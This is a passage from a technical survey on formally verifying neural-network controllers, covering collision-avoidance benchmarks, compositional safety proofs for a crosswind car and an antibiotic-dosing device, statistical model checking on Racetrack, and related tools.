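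Verifying over a longer horizon takes more steps and more computing time, and usually gives looser bounds. Some properties have no final step. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, which no finite run can confirm.

Analysing a single step is sometimes enough to prove a safety property for all time. If every state in a set leads back into the same set, a system that starts there never leaves. In the lane example, the zonotope calculation shows that a car within ±1 is within ±0.75 one step later, so it stays within ±1 at every later step. Interval analysis gives ±1.5, which is too loose to prove this.

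### Properties of the whole system

Property 3, one of nine that engineers wrote for ACAS Xu, requires that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property concerns a single call to the network, and a network verifier can prove or disprove it. Proving it does not show that the two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on where they start, how they move and what the pilots do.

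The VerticalCAS results depend on both the aircraft's descent rate and how the pilot chooses the acceleration. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and descends at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The property requires the vertical distance to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The tools proved it at 19.5 feet per second for both choices, and refuted it at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, it holds if the pilot chooses the middle acceleration but fails if the pilot chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer.

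No advisory could have kept the property true at a descent rate of 25.5 feet per second. The strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and immediately pulls up that hard is still only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds. At 22.5 feet per second, the same manoeuvre keeps the distance above 105 feet, so a safe outcome was possible.

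The proof at 19.5 is weaker than it seems, because picking the most dangerous acceleration each second may not produce the most dangerous ten seconds. A different acceleration could lead the networks to give a worse advisory later.

The property itself is also debatable, because a violation isn't necessarily a near collision. Sasaki and colleagues define a near collision as a vertical distance below 100 feet and a horizontal distance below 500 feet. But the benchmark checks only the vertical distance, and after ten seconds the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

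### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, verify a simple model of a car in a crosswind, on a straight road six metres wide. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre and returns a change in its sideways velocity. To prove that the car stays on the road, they need the following property: if both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then

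output + 2 × current reading − previous reading

lies between −1.25 and 1.25.

But the software converts each reading r from metres into (r + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, so readings from −4 to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1. The verifier then has to look for scaled inputs x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and an output y, for which 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y is at most 2.75 or at least 5.25. An expert on cars would have trouble recognising this as the same property.

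A mistake in the conversion could be dangerous. If the car's software assumes a range of −5 to 5 instead, it converts a reading of 3 metres, the edge of the road, to 0.8, which is 2.4 metres on the network's scale. The proof about the network is still correct, but the car steers as if it were 60 centimetres further from the edge than it is.

Daggitt and colleagues divide the full proof into three statements:

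- This network satisfies the property in its own numbers.
- Any network that does so gives a controller that satisfies the property in metres.
- Any such controller keeps the car on the road.

Network verifiers can prove the statement about the network. People can prove the statement about the road using an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks the proofs they construct. Neither tool suits the statement that connects the network's numbers to metres. Network verifiers can't handle arbitrary conversion software, and someone using a theorem prover would have to write out and reason about a property that may involve tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap.

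The conversion also causes trouble when data isn't continuous. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of a yes/no input coded as 1 or 0. A verifier that considers only these two values has to treat them as separate cases, so ten such inputs produce 1,024 cases. Verifiers usually allow every value between 0 and 1 instead, but may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither yes nor no.

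### Inputs that nobody can describe

The controllers in ARCH-COMP receive quantities such as positions and speeds. The controller of a car with a camera receives pixels, which depend on the car's position but also on the light, the rain and the dirt on the lens. To compute a reachable set for such a car, a tool would need a set containing every image the camera could produce at each position, and nobody has a formula for that set of images.

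A common substitute is to take small regions around the training images, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain. A new image can easily fall outside all of them. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues mention another approach in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. Researchers train a second network to generate plausible images for each state, then verify the system with those images. This proof applies to the real car only if the generator can produce every image that matters. If its training images all show dry roads, the proof may not cover wet ones.

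Often there is no property to prove. Daggitt and colleagues say their method doesn't easily apply to vision or language because these fields lack clear criteria for a correct answer.

### Doubtful models and changing networks

Even when the inputs are simple, the equations may not describe the real system. The airplane benchmark sets both the aircraft's mass and the strength of gravity to 1, and doesn't model aerodynamic forces separately. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing tools, but a proof about this model would not certify a real aircraft.

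Small details in the model of a system can change the result of verification. In the single pendulum benchmark, the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and its output stays constant in between. Three tools proved that the controller works. The fourth, immrax, can handle only controllers that react continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails. An engineer who models the timing incorrectly could therefore prove a property that the real device violates.

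*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes similar trouble with physical machines. In a project on grasping space debris, requirements appeared satisfied in simulation, but tests revealed gaps between them and what the hardware could do. Another project concerns an underwater vehicle that operates in ocean currents and whose dynamics are only partly known. Its engineers can allow for this by widening the limits in the model, but that also makes the reachable sets larger. Sampling simulated runs instead avoids that growth, but the samples are only as realistic as the simulator.

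A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so, as Dolcetti and colleagues point out, verifying a model once is enough only as long as the model doesn't change. After retraining, a tool that computed reachable sets for the whole loop has to start again, since every set depended on the old network. Daggitt and colleagues avoid some of this work by dividing the proof. Their argument about the road applies to any controller with the required property, so only the network's part needs a new proof. Their tool stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, and the overall proof fails if the file changes.

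### Is it a programming-language problem?

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that many of these difficulties come from the languages people use to describe networks and properties. Daggitt and colleagues report that engineers usually write the specification three times, once each for training, the network verifier and the theorem prover. Only human judgement ensures that the three versions agree.

In 2025, VNN-LIB, the standard query language, had no formal definition, and a query could refer to only one network. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. ONNX, the format for the networks themselves, was also imprecise. Its documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without defining it mathematically.

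They list five features that a good framework should have:

- languages with a precise meaning
- support for the embedding gap
- a reliable link between the network in the proof and the one that runs
- proofs that a separate program can check
- training towards the same property that the verifier checks

No tool has all five. By their count, Vehicle has three and α,β-CROWN, the leading network verifier, has none.

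Their ideal is a single language for training, specification and proof, in which a program's types specify what it must do and the compiler checks that it does. They admit this language would have to compete with well-established tools, and that checking such detailed types efficiently is still difficult. It also wouldn't remove the embedding gap, because someone would still have to prove that the conversions are correct. In the short term they favour formal interfaces, which state precisely what each existing tool accepts and guarantees, much like contracts between components.

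The argument is convincing for the embedding gap, incompatible tools and keeping track of proofs after retraining. ARCH-COMP provides some further evidence. Its specifications are in plain text, and in the one for attitude control, the system should not reach an unsafe set, but the stated aim is to show that this "does not hold". Three tools reported that the system avoids the set. For immrax, the table lists the property as false, while the text describes it as verified. A formal specification would at least have settled what the tools had to prove.

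But a better language would not make reachable sets smaller. The teams that tried the docking benchmark had already translated it for their own tools, and they still couldn't prove the property. Daggitt and colleagues state that Vehicle can't verify any property that its underlying verifier doesn't support. A better language also wouldn't help an engineer determine which images a camera will produce or how strong the ocean currents will be. Cordeiro and colleagues themselves list scalability and finding suitable specifications among the challenges for physical systems, which they discuss only briefly.

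So the argument covers perhaps half of the obstacles, mostly those that involve stating properties and connecting proofs. These may matter disproportionately to a certifier, because a tool can return "verified" for a mistranslated property even though the intended one was never proved. When a reachable set grows too large, the tool returns "unknown", so everyone can see that there is no proof.

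## Can a proof about the system be assembled from proofs about its parts?

A proof about the system can be assembled from proofs about its parts if engineers can find a property of the network that is strong enough to guarantee the whole system's safety but that a trained network can still satisfy. They have built such proofs for a few small controllers, with guarantees that hold indefinitely. The method is much weaker for systems with cameras, where part of the argument must rely on measured or assumed error rates.

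### Splitting the proof

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write a system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ (phi) of the whole system, they choose a property ψ (psi) of the network and prove two statements:

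1. N satisfies ψ.
2. For every function f that satisfies ψ, the system W(S(f)) satisfies Φ.

N is one such function, so W(S(N)) satisfies Φ. The network verifier doesn't need a model of the physics, and the theorem prover doesn't need the network's weights.

The paper builds on Vehicle, the tool that addresses the embedding gap. An engineer writes ψ once, in Vehicle's language. The compiler translates ψ into a training objective, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and code for a theorem prover.

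### The car in the crosswind

Their main example is the car on the six-metre road. Each step of the model works as follows:

- The wind speed changes by some amount d, which is at most 1 in either direction.
- The car moves sideways by its velocity plus the wind speed.
- The sensor reports the car's distance from the centre, with an error of at most 0.25.
- The network receives the new reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and the software adds its output N to the car's velocity.

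Let p₁, p₀ and p′ be the previous, current and next positions. The car's last move was p₀ − p₁ and its next move is p′ − p₀. Between the two, the velocity changes by N and the wind by d, so

(p′ − p₀) − (p₀ − p₁) = N + d, which gives p′ = N + 2p₀ − p₁ + d.

The network receives readings, not true positions. If the errors are e₀ and e₁, then p₀ = x₀ − e₀ and p₁ = x₁ − e₁. Substituting these gives

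p′ = (N + 2x₀ − x₁) + d − 2e₀ + e₁.

As before, the property ψ is that the part in brackets lies between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre. The wind adds at most 1, and the sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, which keeps the car on the road. The next reading is within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the following step.

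The argument still needs a safe start. If the car starts at the centre with no wind and no sideways velocity, its first move is at most 1 and its first reading is at most 1.25. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

No error accumulates, because the proof never computes a new reachable set from an old one. A step-by-step tool would have trouble with this car, since the wind can grow by 1 at every step and reach 100 after a hundred steps. The proof only needs a limit on how much the wind changes at each step. Leaving the wind itself unlimited is also a weakness of the model, because cancelling a wind of 100 takes a sideways velocity of about 100, and a real car's sideways velocity is limited.

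Daggitt and colleagues proved this result in four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

### How much room ψ leaves

Here we find ψ by working backwards from the 3 metres the road allows. The wind and the sensor can account for 1.75 metres of that, which leaves 1.25 for the network. The network's output must therefore be within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀.

On a road 3.5 metres wide, the network would have no margin for error. The formula itself would keep the car on the road, but a trained network that deviated from it slightly could fail. On a narrower road, even the formula would not be enough. Better sensors would help, since reducing the sensor's maximum error by one centimetre increases the network's margin by three centimetres.

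A network can also violate ψ and still be safe. For example, a network might return exactly x₁ − 2x₀ whenever both readings are within 2 metres, and 100 otherwise. It violates ψ badly at a reading of 3, but a car that starts at the centre never produces such a reading, because the wind and the sensor errors alone can't move it more than 1.75 metres from the centre. A counterexample to ψ therefore shows that this proof fails, but we still have to check whether the system is safe.

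### A device that doses an antibiotic

Daggitt and colleagues also apply the scheme to a simulated medical device that gives a patient vancomycin at regular intervals. The network calculates the dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The system is safe if the concentration never exceeds a limit.

A dose D adds the following concentration after time t:

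C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. This contribution peaks at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

The property ψ is that the concentration just before a dose, plus the peak of the new dose, stays within the limit. This is enough if the device always waits at least as long as a dose takes to peak. Every earlier dose is then declining when the next one arrives, so the total can't exceed that sum. Induction over the doses proves safety for all time.

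The code in the paper's appendix uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30. With these values, each unit of the drug raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415. At a concentration of 20, ψ allows a dose of about 240 units, and at 29 it allows about 24.

The proof is about 1,200 lines of Rocq. Marabou verified a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, which the team had trained to satisfy ψ. The team believes the Rocq proof is the first in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

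A network that always returned zero would satisfy ψ too. The theorem rules out an overdose, but it doesn't show that the patient receives enough of the drug to recover.

The property that Marabou verified also differs slightly from ψ, the property in the safety argument, at the limit itself. At a concentration of exactly 30, ψ allows no dose. Daggitt and colleagues had to adapt the specification because of the way Marabou handles strict inequalities. Their adapted code requires the dose to be positive at every concentration, and also below 0.001 when the concentration is above 99 per cent of the limit. At exactly 30, any such dose violates ψ, but by less than 0.00005, which makes no medical difference.

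### Starting from a safe envelope

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, obtain ψ from a control envelope, which describes all the actions a controller may take in each state. They use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe. A procedure called ModelPlex then converts the envelope into a formula about the current state and the chosen action, and this formula is ψ, the requirement on the network.

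*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates this with a car that must stay at a positive position p. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any velocity for which p + Tv is positive. For example, if p is 3 and T is half a second, v must be above −6. With any allowed velocity, the car is still at a positive position when the controller next runs, so the argument repeats.

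The network must satisfy the formula only in states that the safety proof covers, which here are those with positive positions. Teuber and colleagues prove in general that if a verifier finds no covered state in which the network's action violates the formula, the system with the network is safe for unlimited time.

But neither program checks that the other has analysed the same ψ. Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, call this composing the proofs with pen and paper, and say their own work is the first to connect the two parts inside a theorem prover.

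Formulas from real envelopes are also hard to verify because they contain products of variables and many separate cases, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The formula for VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system, had up to 112 distinct conditions. Rewriting it in the obvious way could have produced 39 trillion queries, but Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm that needs about 19,000.

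### When trained networks fail the test

VerticalCAS uses a different network depending on its previous advice. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from earlier research on safe collision avoidance and analysed eight networks for the case where the other aircraft flies level. Their analysis covers height differences of up to 8,000 feet, compared with a range of four feet in the ARCH-COMP benchmark.

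Two of the eight networks passed, those for the previous advice "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six had counterexamples in 5,259 to 49,428 separate regions of the input space. In one counterexample, the network's advice changes from climb to descend, which leads six seconds later to a near collision that better advice would have avoided. The analysis leaves out the advice "clear of conflict", and the two networks that passed also had counterexamples when the other aircraft could climb or descend.

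Prebet and colleagues got a similar result for a car on a single-lane highway. They proved an envelope safe for unlimited time, even if the car's reaction time and braking force vary within limits. They trained two networks in the simulator supplied with the task, and both violated the envelope.

Ordinary testing can miss such failures. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but their analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because of gusts too unlikely to appear in tests. They write that the shortage of networks that stay safe indefinitely now limits further case studies.

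When a network fails to satisfy ψ, engineers can train it towards ψ. This worked for the dosing device, although that is one small network in a simulation. They can also look for a weaker ψ, but then they have to prove the system safe again, and there may be no weaker ψ that keeps it safe, as the narrow road example shows.

They can also use ψ while the system is running. Prebet and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A monitor checks each action against ψ and replaces any that violates it with an action from a simpler backup controller. A shield chooses the action that the network ranks highest among those that ψ allows. Either way, the guarantee comes from the envelope, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. But a monitor needs a safe backup action and accurate measurements. If the sensor reports the car ahead as further away than it is, the monitor may approve a dangerous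 action.

Engineers still depend mostly on people who understand the system to specify ψ itself. The dosing property required some pharmacology, and the aircraft envelope came from years of research. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using language models to suggest such specifications from requirements documents, which people and programs would then check. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the idea.

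### Mixing proofs with tests and assumptions

Engineers can often prove things about only some of a system's parts. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs with weaker evidence and computes a lower bound on the probability that the whole system is safe.

Each component has a contract, which states what it may assume about its surroundings and what it then guarantees. For a car's brakes, for example, the guarantee is that after a signal to brake fully, the speed falls by a fixed amount or reaches zero. The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

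- a proof in the theorem prover Lean, which counts as a probability of 1
- simulated runs, which give a lower bound on the probability at a chosen confidence
- an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification, with a probability that the user supplies.

To combine two contracts, the tool adds their failure probabilities. If one holds in at least a fraction p₁ of runs and the other in at least p₂, both hold in at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, even if their failures are related. The tool multiplies their confidence levels, which is valid only if engineers gathered the evidence for each contract independently.

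Their first case study is an emergency braking system. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the software takes the median. The manufacturers are supposed to guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both are accurate to within 0.1 metres, so is the median, whatever the camera's estimate. Vin and colleagues can therefore prove the perception contract for scenes that meet both conditions, about 35 per cent of those simulated, and spend all their simulation time on the rest.

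The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. Its conditions for reliable sensors and steering hold in 53 per cent of the scenes. Each analysis used eight hours of simulation:

| Analysis | Runs simulated | Runs covered by proof and assumptions | Violations | Lower bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, tests in all conditions | 3,594 | 0 | 220 | 91.55% | 99.8% |
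| Braking, compositional | 3,643 | 1,876 | 197 | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone, tests in all conditions | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% | 99.9% |
| Drone, compositional | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% | 99.9% |

In the drone results, the compositional analysis improves the bound by counting runs it did not simulate as successes. If n runs all succeed, the lower bound on the probability of success at confidence c is (1 − c)^(1/n). For c = 0.999 and n = 1,752, this is 99.61 per cent. The compositional analysis simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 as successes, so n = 3,718 and the bound rises to 99.81 per cent. The higher bound is valid only if the assumptions about the sensors and the steering, which justify the extra successes, are correct.

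For the braking system, the tool combined a bound of 95.59 per cent for perception with an assumed 99 per cent for the brakes, which gives 94.59 per cent. The car could still come too close in one run out of 18, so this evidence is not enough to approve a real car.

Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes of compositional analysis gave a better bound for the braking system than eight hours of testing the whole system. But the baseline measured how often the perceived distance was wrong by more than 0.1 metres, rather than how often the car came too close to the one ahead, and then added the same assumption about the brakes. A wrong reading need not cause a dangerous approach, so a direct test of the whole system might have produced a higher bound. The drone's baseline did test the whole system, and the advantage was smaller there, with four hours of compositional analysis giving a slightly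 better bound than eight hours of testing.

The published counts for the braking system also conflict. If perception never failed in the conditions that the manufacturers guarantee, the overall failure rate should be about 3.6 per cent, as in the compositional analysis. The baseline should then have recorded about 128 violations in its 3,594 runs, but it recorded 220, a difference too large to be chance. Perhaps the simulated sensors do not meet their guarantee, in which case the figure of 94.59 per cent is too high, or perhaps the two sets of runs differed in some other way.

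The time needed to write the proofs may matter less in future. Writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand took significant time, but Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity for the drone in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust Claude, because ScenicProver generates the statements and Lean checks the proofs, although Lean doesn't check the assumptions about the sensors and the steering.

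### Networks that see

Neither case study contains a trained vision network. The simulated sensors add errors to the true value, and the camera's error is a small random number. A real camera needs a network to turn images into distances, and a verifier can't prove how accurate that network is, because nobody can describe every image it might receive.

Zheng and colleagues recommend giving such a network an explicit contract that lists the conditions under which it should work, such as light, weather and sensor quality, and the accuracy to expect. They stress that the contract documents what the network should do but doesn't guarantee that it will. Engineers have to support the contract with data, and what the data can show depends on the contract's form.

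The simplest form is a fixed error limit, such as the 0.25 metres in the crosswind example. It can be used directly in a proof, but testing cannot establish that it always holds, and one image that produces a larger error is enough to disprove it.

A conformal bound replaces the fixed limit with a statistical one. Suppose engineers measure the network's error on 999 images for which they know the true distance, sort the errors and take the 990th smallest. If a new image comes from the same source as those 999, the network's error on it will be at most that value with probability at least 99 per cent. This holds for any network, however badly trained, although a bad network will have a large bound.

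Zheng and colleagues point to recent work on bounds that depend on the state. A camera might be accurate to 0.1 metres near the centre of the road but only 0.4 near the edge. In the crosswind proof, the sensor's share would then be 0.3 near the centre and 1.2 near the edge. The controller could deviate from the formula by 1.7 near the centre but only 0.8 near the edge, and ψ would have to cover readings up to 3.4. With a single limit of 0.4 on the camera's error, the controller could deviate by only 0.8 everywhere.

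A conformal bound covers one image, but the induction needs every reading to be accurate. If each reading is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one wrong reading in 50 steps could be as high as 50 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence in the whole run, this method needs a bound that holds for 99.98 per cent of images, which takes at least 4,999 measured images for each part of the road. It cannot give a guarantee for unlimited time, because any fixed chance of error adds up.

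Engineers could instead measure the largest error in each of 999 complete runs to get a bound on the error over a whole run. But the controller affects where the car goes, and therefore which images the camera takes. If they changed the controller, they would have to repeat the runs and measurements, which splitting the proof was meant to avoid.

A contract can also give separate error probabilities for different scenarios, such as 0.1 per cent on a dry road and 2 per cent in rain. A probabilistic model checker could then calculate from these how often a run fails. The list of scenarios limits how accurate the calculation can be. The calculation also usually treats errors in successive images as unrelated, although dirt on the lens can spoil every image until someone cleans it.

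Engineers can test all these assumptions in a simulator or on a test track, where they know the true distance, but usually not on the road, where the car relies on the camera to estimate it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a network should report "unknown" when conditions fall outside its contract. This helps if the system can reliably recognise those conditions, but doing so may require another network.

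### What nobody has proved

Even in the crosswind example, some steps in the argument are taken on trust. Rocq never checks that the network satisfies ψ. Vehicle adds that statement to the Rocq file as an axiom after Marabou returns "verified". If Marabou is wrong, as some verifiers in VNN-COMP were, Rocq will accept the false statement. Daggitt and colleagues expect to solve this problem with network verifiers that output proofs for a theorem prover to check.

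The proof also depends on Vehicle's compiler being correct. The paper includes an argument that part of the translation is correct, but that argument doesn't cover the last step, which writes the code for each theorem prover. In the appendix, the Agda code correctly converts a reading r to (r + 4)/8. The Rocq code lacks the brackets, so under the usual order of operations it divides only the 4 by 8, and a reading of 3 becomes 3.5 instead of 0.875. This may be only a mistake in the printed version, but Rocq couldn't have detected it, because an axiom about the wrong numbers doesn't contradict anything in Rocq's logic.

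The proof's model of the world also needs evidence from outside the proof. Prebet and colleagues found that the highway simulator they used to train their networks didn't match the written specification they had based their proof on. A network can learn to drive safely in such a simulator and still break the rules that keep the car safe in the proof.

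## How can a network's behaviour be measured by running it in a model of its environment?

The most direct way to measure a network's behaviour is to run it many times in a simulated environment and count how often it fails. If the environment is an MDP, the margin of error is known. The method doesn't require analysing the network's weights, so it also works for networks that no verifier can handle. But the result is an estimate that applies only to the simulated environment, and getting it takes many runs when failures are rare.

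Researchers in the programme Perspicuous Computing introduced this method in 2020 as deep statistical model checking (DSMC), with Racetrack as their test problem.

### From a network to an estimate

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a property from random runs of a Markov chain. In DSMC, the chain comes from an MDP in which the network chooses the actions:

1. The user describes the environment as an MDP and chooses a start state and a property, such as "the car reaches the goal without crashing".
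2. The simulator passes the current state to the network, which returns an action.
3. The simulator draws the next state at random, using the MDP's probabilities for that action.
4. The simulator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the run has satisfied or violated the property, or has reached a maximum length (10,000 steps in the Racetrack experiments).
5. After many runs, the fraction that satisfied the property is the estimate.

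The DSMC team calls the network an oracle, because the simulator asks it for actions without looking inside.

In many problems, some actions are unavailable in some states. A taxi can't pick up a passenger at an empty stop, but a network that drives the taxi may still return "pick up". Replacing this with the network's next-best action would hide the mistake, so the team added an extra state to the MDP. A run enters this state when the network returns an unavailable action, and it never leaves. They call this stalling. A stalled run doesn't reach the goal, and users can also measure the probability of stalling.

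T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and π(s) is the network's action in s. The resulting Markov chain moves from s to s′ with probability T(s, π(s), s′) if π(s) is available in s. Otherwise it moves to the stalled state with probability 1.

The simulator only has to store the current state and never builds this chain, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the number of states.

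### How many runs are enough

Suppose that the true probability is q and that a fraction q̂ of n independent runs satisfies the property. A standard bound says that the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this chance below κ, we need

n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

The DSMC team chose ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, so each estimate should be within one percentage point of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. Since ln(40) is about 3.689, this takes 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the error to 0.005 quadruples the number to 73,778, while raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent only about doubles it, to 38,005. The number of runs required does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network.

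The bound has to work for every value of q, including the worst case of one half, where the results of the runs vary most. When nearly all runs end the same way, far fewer are enough. The usual approximation is

n ≈ 1.96² · q(1 − q) / ε²,

which gives 9,604 runs for q = 0.5, 3,457 for q = 0.1 and 380 for q = 0.01. The team's tool, modes, used different numbers of runs for different cells of the same track, so it evidently adapted to the results instead of always using the fixed number. A rule that stops early needs a safeguard, though. After ten successes in a row, the approximation estimates the variation as zero, and a tool that stopped there would report a probability of exactly 1.

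This explains why the team's analysis was quick for barely trained networks, which nearly always crash, and for well-trained ones, which nearly always reach the goal. Networks in between take longest. The team also tested a simple hand-written controller, which brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. Analysing it required more runs than analysing the neural network because it took more risks and its results varied more.

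### What the Racetrack experiments found

The networks in these experiments are small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Their 15 inputs are the car's position and velocity (four numbers), the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, and the sum of those two distances. They have nine outputs, one for each acceleration.

The team trained the networks by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action. The networks earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost between 20 and 50 for crashing. Rewards shrank by 1 per cent per step, to encourage short routes. The networks learned to stand still or drive in circles when the penalties for crashing were larger than this, and to crash quickly when the penalties were smaller.

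These rewards are a compromise that makes training work, and they don't measure safety. Suppose one network always reaches the goal in 40 steps. Its average reward is 100 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67. Another reaches the goal in 15 steps nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes at step 15, for a penalty of 50 points. Its average is 0.9 × 86 − 0.1 × 43, or about 73, so training would favour it even though it crashes in a tenth of its runs.

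For each of three maps, the team took the network with the highest average reward and estimated its crash probability from every cell, with the car starting from rest and accelerations failing 20 per cent of the time:

- On Barto-small, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1, but higher in the left turn before the goal.
- On Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 in large parts of the map.

The car with the best training score therefore crashed more than half the time from many starting points on two of the three maps.

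The team then ran a stress test on Barto-big in which accelerations failed 50 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent in training. The network's probability of reaching the goal matched that of the best possible policy only near the goal line and was much lower elsewhere. Even the best policy didn't always reach the goal, so a certifier who demanded a success rate close to 100 per cent in these conditions would have to reject every policy.

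More training can also make a network worse in some places. On Barto-big, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, reaching its highest value at 90,000. The probability of reaching the goal rose over the map as a whole, but fell below 0.25 in one area near the start. An engineer who looked only at the training curve would have kept the later network and missed this drop. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

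On the Ring map, the car can reach the goal by either of two routes. The team trained one network with every episode beginning on the starting line. The network found the goal by the bottom route first, kept to that route and never learned to drive in the top half. Starting episodes at random points on the map avoided this. Being unable to drive in the top half may not matter if the car always begins at the starting line, but it does if an obstacle could force the car onto the top route.

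Engineers can use such results to direct training. In a follow-up that Perspicuous Computing describes, the team paused training at regular intervals, used DSMC to find weak regions, and gave those regions priority in the next stage. They report significant improvements in critical situations and on objectives that the usual rewards don't capture.

### Larger tracks

To test how the method scales, the team divided each cell of Barto-big into smaller ones, up to 25 per original cell. The largest version has almost 150 million states. They trained five networks for each size. The time per starting cell grew roughly in proportion to the size of the map, mainly because the runs became longer. The number of runs hardly grew, as the formula predicts.

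The study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years. Most of that time went into analysing every cell, since a finer grid has more starting points. The work is easy to divide among many machines, and an analyst interested in one start state needs to do only a tiny part of it.

At most about one in 6,000 of the 150 million states was a starting point, because the largest grid has 150 × 165 = 24,750 cells, including walls, and the car always starts from rest. The runs pass through many other states, but only those that the network's actions lead to. The team didn't test how the method scales with the size of the network.

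### Calculating the probability exactly

The alternative to sampling is to build the whole Markov chain and calculate p(s), the probability of a crash from state s. This probability is 1 if the car has crashed and 0 if it can no longer crash. In every other state, it is the average of p over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

Take the earlier network that brakes in front of a wall in column 9, moving one column per step. Each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.2. Writing p₈ for the crash probability in column 8, and so on, we get

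- p₈ = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- p₇ = 0.2 × p₈ = 0.04
- p₆ = 0.2 × p₇ = 0.008
- p₅ = 0.2 × p₆ = 0.0016.

A sampling result of "zero, give or take 0.01" would be consistent with this last value, but also with one six times as high.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) automates the calculation for neural networks. The tool starts from the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The model checker Storm then solves the equations. Like DSMC, the tool only calls the network, so the network's architecture doesn't matter.

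They tested it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the collision benchmark, the network has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid:

| Environment | States in MDP | States in chain | Transitions in MDP | Transitions in chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 152 | 34 | under 1 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 5 s |
| Collision, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 119 million | 29 million | 56 min |
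| Collision, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 212 million | 52 million | 70 min |
| Collision, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 360 million | 89 million | failed |

The network shrinks the problem more when it visits less of the environment. The taxi network reaches only 3 per cent of the states. In the collision benchmark, the chain contains every combination of positions for the three objects (10⁶ on the 10 × 10 grid), and only the number of transitions falls. That reduction still made the 10 × 10 grid feasible, whereas Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP. A computer with more memory would handle larger problems, but a third obstacle on that grid could multiply the number of states by 100.

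COOL-MC can also show what happens if a sensor is imprecise. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. The tool then allows every action the network would choose at any of the three levels, and calculates the best and worst probabilities that could result.

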